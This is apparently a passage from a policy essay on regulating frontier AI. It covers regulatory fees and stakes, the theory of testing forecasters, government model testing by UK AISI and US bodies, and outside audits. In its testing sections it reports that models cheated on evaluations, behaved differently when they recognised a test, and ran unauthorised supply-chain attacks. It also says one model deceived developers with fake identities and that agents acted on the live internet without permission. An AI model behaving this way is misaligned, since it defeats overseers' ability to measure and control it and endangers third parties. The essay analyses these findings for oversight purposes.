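A fee can enforce only certain kinds of rules. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that sees only the results of tests on a model's outputs. Its main theorem is that this regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of results is closed and convex. "Closed" is a technical condition about borderline cases. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant.

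Suppose a rule requires an AI service to refuse at least 80 per cent of dangerous cyber requests and at least 80 per cent of dangerous biological ones. Model A refuses 95 per cent of the cyber requests and 70 per cent of the biological ones, and Model B does the reverse. Each model breaks the rule on its own, but a provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 82.5 per cent of each kind, and so complies without improving either model.

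No scheme of fees and rewards can sort these cases correctly, because the mixture's expected reward is the average of A's and B's. If neither A nor B can recover the fee, neither can the mixture, nor an honest single model that refuses 82.5 per cent of each kind. If the mixture makes a profit, at least one of A and B would too. Most checklists have this flaw, because a provider breaks the rule by failing any one item.

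Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator either treat every mixture of bad models as non-compliant, which would shut out some providers that obey the rule, or replace the checklist with one weighted score. But if that score required an average refusal rate of 80 per cent, Model A would comply despite answering 30 per cent of dangerous biological requests. The first option looks better for preventing misuse. A mixed service is also less safe than its average implies, because an attacker can resubmit a biological request until it reaches Model A.

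The paper's experiments are small. In one, a provider mixed three banned patterns of results. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that also banned mixtures did not. Another experiment used image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. An ordinarily trained classifier tended to rely on the background and never earned back its fee of 15 units, while one trained to do well on every subgroup reached the maximum reward of 250. A third simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups. Providers with a gap of 0.5 obeyed the rule but stayed out, because the regulator's statistic overstated the gap. Singh and colleagues calculated the rewards in all three from a formula, so the experiments support the mathematics but give no evidence about how a real developer would respond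 to such a fee.

### What the stake cannot do

The fee condition assumes that the developer knows whether its model is safe. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know this and treat their condition as a minimum. The fee needed to deter an uncertain developer can be much higher. Suppose safe models pass 90 per cent of the time, unsafe ones pass 10 per cent of the time, and a developer thinks its model has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. By its own estimate, it has an 18 per cent chance of passing, so applying is worth $3.6 billion, well above the $2 billion fee. That fee deters only developers that are certain their models are unsafe. The overseer must charge $10 billion to deter any developer that is less than 50 per cent confident its model is safe, and $16.4 billion to deter any that is less than 90 per cent confident.

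*V*, *q* and the fee therefore determine how confident a developer must be before it applies. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) more realistically assumes that neither side knows the truth and the applicant has only a private estimate. The regulator offers a menu of tests at different costs, so an applicant's choice can reveal something about its estimate.

A fee does not deter a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe. Suppose 100 developers are each 99 per cent sure that their models are safe, and ten of them are wrong. All 100 apply whether the fee is $2 billion or $10 billion. At either fee, the test approves on average 81 of the 90 safe models and one of the ten unsafe ones. The overseer's protection against honest error therefore depends entirely on the test's accuracy. A very high fee may even favour the most overconfident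 companies.

The overseer also has to know *q*. If unsafe models really pass 30 per cent of the time, a $2 billion fee leaves an unsafe developer with an expected profit of $4 billion. The overseer can estimate *q* by having specialists build deliberately unsafe models and put them through the test. If 5 out of 50 pass, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent, so a cautious overseer would charge $4.4 billion. Even this may be too little if deliberately unsafe models are easier to catch than accidentally unsafe ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass almost every time, and if unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, no fee can deter unsafe developers without also deterring safe ones.

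An overseer can collect the stake more easily if the developer pays a fee in advance than if it promises to pay later. A developer that has promised a $2.2 billion bond but has only $1 billion to lose still expects to gain $1.1 billion by submitting an unsafe model. The overseer therefore needs the money in an account that the developer can't touch, or a guarantee from a bank that can pay. The overseer can also collect an advance stake before anyone is hurt, unlike a fine imposed after harm.

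Small developers with safe models may be unable to afford the stake. If approval is worth $1.5 billion to such a company, it can't profitably pay a $2 billion fee even if its model is certain to pass. Charging each company a tenth of what approval is worth to it would cut the fee to $150 million and deter unsafe applicants just as well. The company would still have to raise the money, perhaps from investors who can't judge the model either but would have a strong reason to hire someone who can.

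*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) treats it as an error when a good product is never submitted for testing, as well as when a bad product passes. In its model, a company applies only if its product is good enough to justify the cost, and a stricter test raises that threshold. Companies with good products are most likely to drop out when their revenue is low relative to their costs, as it is for makers of drugs for rare diseases. Bates and colleagues add that cautious companies may stay out even when their products are good. Singh and colleagues warn that the costs of entry could strengthen large incumbents. To protect competition, a government might lend small developers the money for the bond, but it would then bear much of the loss if they failed, which would weaken the deterrent.

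### Forecasters who know only the test

An overseer that can't estimate *q* might prefer to judge a developer by its record. For example, the developer could state each day the probability that someone will break its safeguards, and the overseer could later compare these forecasts with what happened. The usual standard is calibration, which means that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

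In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still be calibrated. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example of how such a forecaster can pass a weaker test, which compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. The forecaster begins with 50 per cent. Each day after that, the forecast is 100 per cent if the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of times the event has happened, and 0 per cent if they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half an event, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

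Calibration is harder to game because the overseer checks each forecast percentage separately, and the forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the probabilities by which nature chooses the outcomes. Announcing those probabilities, suitably rounded, would keep the expected calibration error small.
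2. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the minimax theorem implies that a player who may randomise can guarantee the same expected result without knowing the opponent's strategy.
3. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps the expected error small whatever nature does.

Later results extend this from calibration to much broader classes of test. Their conditions differ in ways that matter:

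- **Foster and Vohra (1998)** cover calibration only. The forecaster may randomise, and nature may react to earlier forecasts but can't see the current one before choosing the outcome. Over a long enough run, the forecaster is almost certain to be close to calibrated on any sequence of outcomes.
- **Sandroni (2003)** covers any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods, using only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed. The test must pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the data. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can then pass with at least the same probability on every sequence.
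- **Olszewski and Sandroni (2008)** remove the fixed end date. They require that a rejection at any date depend only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that date, and that the test pass the truth with probability 1 − ε for every process. An ignorant forecaster can then pass with probability 1 − ε − δ, where δ can be as small as one likes, even if the tester has unlimited data.

Passing such a test is almost no evidence of knowledge, because the test must accept the true probabilities, whatever they are. Suppose some random way of generating outcomes made every ignorant forecaster fail. A forecaster could still pass by announcing the probabilities it implies, which the test would have to accept as correct. Keeping the test secret doesn't help because, as Foster and Vohra point out, facing an unknown test is like facing a lottery over known ones.

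These theorems don't undermine the fee scheme, because the scheme's overseer specifies in advance which results an unsafe model tends to produce, and the test can reject those results. A forecasting test that must accept every possible truth has no such knowledge built in.

### Ways round the impossibility results

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that an overseer can do better by requiring a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, instead of asking for one forecast at a time. For ten days of yes-or-no events, that means 1,023 forecasts. The overseer can then use predictions about situations that never arose, and some tests of this kind pass a true theory without letting an ignorant expert be sure of passing. However, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that if the overseer accepts any theory as a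 candidate, no test that passes the truth can discredit a strategic expert within a number of periods fixed in advance, so a developer may have replaced the model long before the developer's theory fails.

Comparing experts is faster than testing one alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The tester checks whose forecasts gave the observed outcomes a higher probability. Suppose one expert puts the monthly chance of a safeguard failure at 2 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Two years without a failure would be about 7.7 times as likely under the first forecast, while two failures in that time would be nearly four times as likely under the second. However, the test still picks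 a winner when neither expert knows the true probabilities.

Limits on computation may also make tests harder to game. The impossibility theorems prove that a winning strategy exists, but the forecaster may not be able to calculate it. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that an uninformed forecaster could pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a randomised procedure that, with probability close to one, generates outcomes on which every forecasting program in a broad class is miscalibrated for part of the sequence. Both results depend on outcomes built to be hard to predict, and nothing suggests that attacks on AI safeguards follow such a pattern. A developer also needs only a running total to game the average forecast.

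The overseer can also rule out, by assumption, some of the ways outcomes could arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, provided that the order of the outcomes carries no information. This condition might hold for repeated attacks on one unchanged model, but it would fail once the developer updated the model or attackers shared what they had learned.

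Finally, the overseer can return to using stakes. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) ask in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* whether a contract can attract every expert and repel a charlatan. No contract can do so if expertise means already knowing something about the probabilities, because the charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold. If expertise instead means being able to find out more, a contract that attracts every expert can repel charlatans who hold certain beliefs, but never every charlatan.

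In an example based on theirs, an event has either a 75 or a 25 per cent chance of happening, and a pilot study points to the right figure three times in four. The overseer offers $45 million to anyone who names the less likely outcome and agrees to pay $100 million if it occurs. A charlatan who thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects to lose $5 million and declines. An expert who spends $5 million on the study cuts the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5 per cent and expects a net gain of $2.5 million. A charlatan who is 60 per cent sure of one outcome would still accept, expecting to gain $5 million.

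### Using a developer's risk forecasts

Regulators shouldn't treat a developer more lightly just because its predictions are calibrated. If safeguards fail on alternate days, a developer that gives a 50 per cent chance of failure every day is as calibrated as one that correctly predicts each failure, but only the second knows anything useful about the safeguards.

Other parts of the theory fit frontier AI less well, including its reliance on many forecasts. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026), Foster and Vohra's guarantee allows total calibration error to grow with the two-thirds power of the number of forecasts. The bound on average error therefore shrinks only with the cube root of that number, so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. A developer that forecasts monthly and replaces its model after six months makes only six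 forecasts about that model. With so few, it is hard to game calibration and also hard to learn anything from the record.

The theorems also assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcomes or how they are recorded, but a developer can do both. If it predicts five serious incidents in a quarter and finds seven, it may be tempted to classify two as minor. The overseer therefore needs its own record of outcomes, or one from an outside body.

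*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* criticises this whole literature for leaving out what the tester gains from learning whether the expert is informed. An overseer gains a better decision about release, so it should ask for forecasts that bear on that decision. Before a testing campaign, a developer could state the chance that skilled attackers will break its safeguards within ten hours, within a hundred hours, and within a hundred hours if they have already found a partial weakness. The idea of committing to conditional forecasts in advance comes from Dekel and Feinberg. If an outside group forecasts the same campaign, the overseer can compare the two sets of forecasts without judging the reasoning behind either.

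Such forecasts concern events that happen often enough to be counted. A developer could predict ordinary safeguard failures well and still be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe, which may depend on capabilities that never appeared in testing.

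## Government testing of AI models

A fee or a bond deters developers of unsafe models only if a test can catch those models reasonably often. Several governments now do some of this testing themselves. Their tests have produced some of the best public evidence about frontier models, but using the scores to make decisions takes a lot of skill.

### What a test consists of

A tester first needs access to the model. Members of the public can only send it requests and read its replies, and the developer's filters may block either. UK AISI often gets more access. In its cyber tests, it has switched off the classifiers (filters that detect and block hacking requests) to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them.

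The tester also needs a set of tasks. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, it used 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts.

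A language model only produces text, so the tester builds software around it that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and ends the attempt when time or money runs out. Testers call this software a harness, or scaffolding. A program or a person then scores each attempt.

Finally, someone has to infer a risk from the score. To judge whether GPT-5.5 endangers hospitals, an official has to ask how a hospital's network differs from the simulated one and whether criminals could get the model without its filters. The score is also uncertain, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

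### How much a clean record proves

Developers often want to show that a model does not fail, and statistics limit how far any number of tests can show this. If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

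After n trials without a failure, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 1 per cent after 300 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. Even a rate that low can matter, because a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail ten times a day.

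Three million short questions are affordable, but three million long tasks would cost about $500 million and take more than six months, even with 10,000 running at once. This estimate assumes each task matches the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's latest cyber range, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

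The bound of 3/*n* also assumes that the scorer notices every failure and that the trials are independent. If the scorer misses half the failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures support a bound of only 2 per cent. If a tester puts 30 questions to a model ten times each, and the model always responds to the same question in the same way, the 300 results count as only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. An official with no technical training can ask about both assumptions.

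The risk of deliberate misuse is harder to bound, because attackers don't choose requests at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 defeats a safeguard, 300 random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. It makes more sense to measure how much skilled work it takes to break the safeguard. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

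### Choices that change the score

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by finding a stored answer instead of solving the problem.

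Scoring matters this much because a horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. A model might attempt 100 tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly at 40, failing at 40 and cheating on 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those attempts, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, which puts the horizon below, at or above that length respectively. None of the three rules is obviously wrong, because a model that cheated hasn't shown that it can do the task but may well have been able to. Cheating is also common. AISI (2026) found it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

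The harness can matter as much as the scoring. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, which used OpenAI features for managing the information a model keeps in view during a long task. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with rival models, because they are all tested with the standard harness. But an overseer checking a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous should pay more attention to the higher score, since a determined attacker would use the best harness available. AISI also found that measured capability and the apparent speed of progress both change with the limit on computing power.

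Scorers can miss how a model reached its answer. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake along the way.

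An official can't easily tell which of these choices is right, but can require testers to record them before seeing any results and to report the score under each reasonable alternative. If every score leads to the same decision, the official doesn't need to settle the technical argument. But if a rule applies to models with a horizon above 100 hours, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of that threshold, so the official knows the decision needs an expert.

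### UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026

AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. The model starts on a machine with a network connection but no login details, and has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems.

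Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

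It is less clear how much danger the result implies. Help Net Security lists several reasons to discount it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access. But AISI thought a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guiding the model could have produced stronger results.

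The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, then interpreted the score. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A government with a testing institute but no agency like the NCSC would have known much less about how to respond to the score.

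In September, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would act without permission. The testers gave models a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether the models attacked software outside the task's scope. In a supply chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still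 occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI claimed in its launch document that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But AISI found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings could be correct, because a model may behave well in ordinary programming and badly in a simulated hacking exercise. Government tests are valuable partly because the developer doesn't choose the setting. An official who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have wrongly ranked Astra as less prone than Sol to unauthorised attacks.

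AISI's main reservation about its result was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit both published percentages, GPT-5.5 could also have a true rate of about 6 per cent, close to Sol's, despite its clean record.

Tests can also cause harm. In July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI reported that in 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent had acted on the live internet without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

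According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI then began to restrict internet access and monitor agents in real time. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A government that wants realistic tests of dangerous models therefore needs security engineers as well as people who can design the tests.

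### The Volkswagen precedent

AI models can recognise tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Car regulators have faced a similar problem. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car follows a published driving pattern on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road.

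Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The engineers published their results in 2014. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen offered a recall that did little to fix the problem. Regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

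The engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't need to find or understand the software that cheated the laboratory test. They measured the same pollutant in ordinary driving and compared the result with the laboratory figure. An overseer with little expertise could pay someone to do the same. This method is harder to copy for AI because the developer holds the records of how people use its model, and many of them are private, whereas anyone could get a Volkswagen and drive it. An AI overseer would need a right to have somebody independent examine a random sample of those records. The engineers could also measure nitrogen oxides directly, but a tester looking for a rare kind of sabotage may not recognise it.

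### Who can demand a test

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to hand one over or delay a release. It has still had early access to some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mint.

The United States also relies on developers' consent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing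 requirement. However, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the order builds significant institutions for reviewing models before release.

The White House finalised the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive".

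The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish its testing procedure, the risks it tests for and a list of the models it has reviewed.

The American AI Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, before first releasing them and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model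 anyway, MeriTalk reports.

The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the model's source code. The Act does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before they release a model.

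| Regime | Can a developer refuse access? | When testing happens | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | By agreement, often before release | AISI can warn the developer or the public but cannot stop a release |
| US order of June 2026 | Yes | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The order creates no power to block a release |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | No | 30 to 60 days before release | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations first |
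| EU AI Act | No, once the Commission formally requests it | At any time, if the legal conditions hold | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

### Voluntary or mandatory review

Supporters of voluntary review worry about delay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Another concern is abuse. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the administration could use even the voluntary order's rules on trusted partners against companies in conflict with it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that this worry is not hypothetical, since the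 Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority suggests that developers may also be more open with testers who cannot block their products.

These are good reasons to be careful about giving officials a veto. If they can't judge a model's safety, they can't use a veto well, and nobody can easily tell a cautious refusal from a vindictive one.

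The main argument for compulsion is that a developer with doubts about its model can stay out of a voluntary scheme. A sceptical overseer would treat staying out as a bad sign, provided it was visible. The American framework lets both sides conceal whether a review took place, so customers and investors can't penalise a developer for avoiding one. Gottheimer argues, more practically, that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to leaving public safety to the discretion of a few executives, but also thinks a review designed with the companies and run by intelligence officials would be no better.

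A mandatory review with too few reviewers may achieve little. Under the proposed American law, an NSA team that could handle two models at a time would complete about 24 reviews a year if each took 30 days. If five developers each submitted eight new or substantially changed models, 16 of the 40 would go ahead unreviewed, or 28 if every review took the full 60 days. Developers could make this worse by submitting several models at once. Although the law would give the NSA formal authority over every release, in practice the developers would often decide.

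Requiring developers to give testers access to a model is easier to justify than requiring approval before release, because officials need a great deal of expertise to decide whether a model may go on sale but none to insist on access. The EU's approach is closer to requiring access, since it can compel a developer to provide it without delaying every release. Its weakness is that the Commission might not start investigating a dangerous model until millions of people are already using it.

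### Whether a state can acquire the expertise

The UK has come closest. Mint reports that AISI is about three years old, has an annual budget of about £66 million and employs more than 100 technical staff. Many came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. A government can therefore recruit good people without matching industry salaries, at least while it needs only a hundred or so, but it is less clear how long they will stay.

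Skilled labor may be a bigger obstacle to testing than computing costs. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. The larger expense was the five months of skilled work spent building the range. AISI will have to keep doing such work, because a test that every new model passes can no longer be used to compare them.

The European Commission put the EU AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that number included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The office hires on the Commission's pay scales, which were not designed to compete with those of AI companies. It can appoint outside experts to fill some of the gaps in expertise, but its own staff still have to choose those experts and understand their findings.

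CAISI, the American testing institute, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the White House forced out its director, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who already ran the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, then became acting director, as Financial Express reports in *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

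The Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's order. The institute continued to test models internally. However, AISI has released an assessment of Kimi K3 that it conducted with the American institute. The Chinese model trailed the leading American ones in cyber capability.

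By October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Cairncross and another presidential adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress findings. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. They may be right, but if the institute doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't check whether politics has changed them.

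The British and American experiences suggest that a state can build expertise in a few years and damage it in a few months. Even the British success is narrow, because AISI's best-known results concern cyberattacks, where testers can check whether a model recovered a password, and nobody has an equally clear test for a hidden objective.

### Dependence on industry and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to see problems as the companies do.

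Public testers depend on the industry for staff. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, had run a research team at OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Someone who has built these models knows where to look for problems, so a ban on hiring from the companies would leave an institute less able to test their claims. A rule that keeps former employees from assessing their old employer for a year or two would weaken testing less.

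Dependence on companies for voluntary access is probably more dangerous. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result risks losing early access to the next model, so it might soften its wording or delay publication without being asked. A legal right to access would remove much of this pressure.

There is some evidence of industry influence in the United States. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) notes that the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and relaunched it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. An earlier draft of Trump's executive order allowed the government 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed version allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The companies got most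 of what they wanted, but the president had his own reasons to avoid delay, so the result doesn't prove that the companies controlled the decision.

Other evidence counts against regulatory capture. AISI published damaging findings about Astra and disclosed an incident that embarrassed itself and Anthropic. The US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 against the company's wishes. Security officials gave the order to stop publishing, while OpenAI argued for a stronger CAISSI. OpenAI may have done so out of public spirit, or because it preferred civilian testers it already knew to intelligence officials who might delay its releases.

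The troubles at CAISI look more like political control than industry capture, and AISI's published work shows little sign of either. But AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and outsiders can't see what the institute decided not to publish. AISI could make capture easier to detect by listing every model it tests and recording any changes to its findings that a developer requested.

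Protecting testing from political control requires different measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Because they depend on the Defense Department and not on developers' money, they would be better protected from company pressure than from government pressure.

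## Outside auditors: who chooses them, pays them and publishes their findings

A government that has no testing institute of its own can make developers hire outside auditors and then act on the auditors' reports. Stock market regulators already rely on accountants in this way. The arrangement spares officials from having to judge a model themselves, but it works only if four things are true:

1. The auditor has the skill to judge the developer's claims.
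2. The developer gives the auditor enough access to check them.
3. The auditor truthfully reports what it finds.
4. The overseer can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

Modest weaknesses in an auditor's skill, access and honesty compound quickly. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and an auditor has an 80 per cent chance of being able to recognise it, an 80 per cent chance of getting the access needed to find it and an 80 per cent chance of reporting it once found. The overseer would then hear about the flaw only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

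An official who can't judge a safety claim may not be able to judge an audit of that claim either. If the official accepts a superficial $200,000 audit as readily as a thorough $1 million one, developers have little reason to pay for the thorough one. Auditors are still somewhat easier to judge than models. An auditor does similar work for several clients, so an overseer can compare its results with those of other auditors. The overseer can also check whether the auditor ran the tests it describes.

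### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. They also define four "AI assurance levels", which indicate how much an auditor saw and how far readers can rely on its conclusions.

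| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
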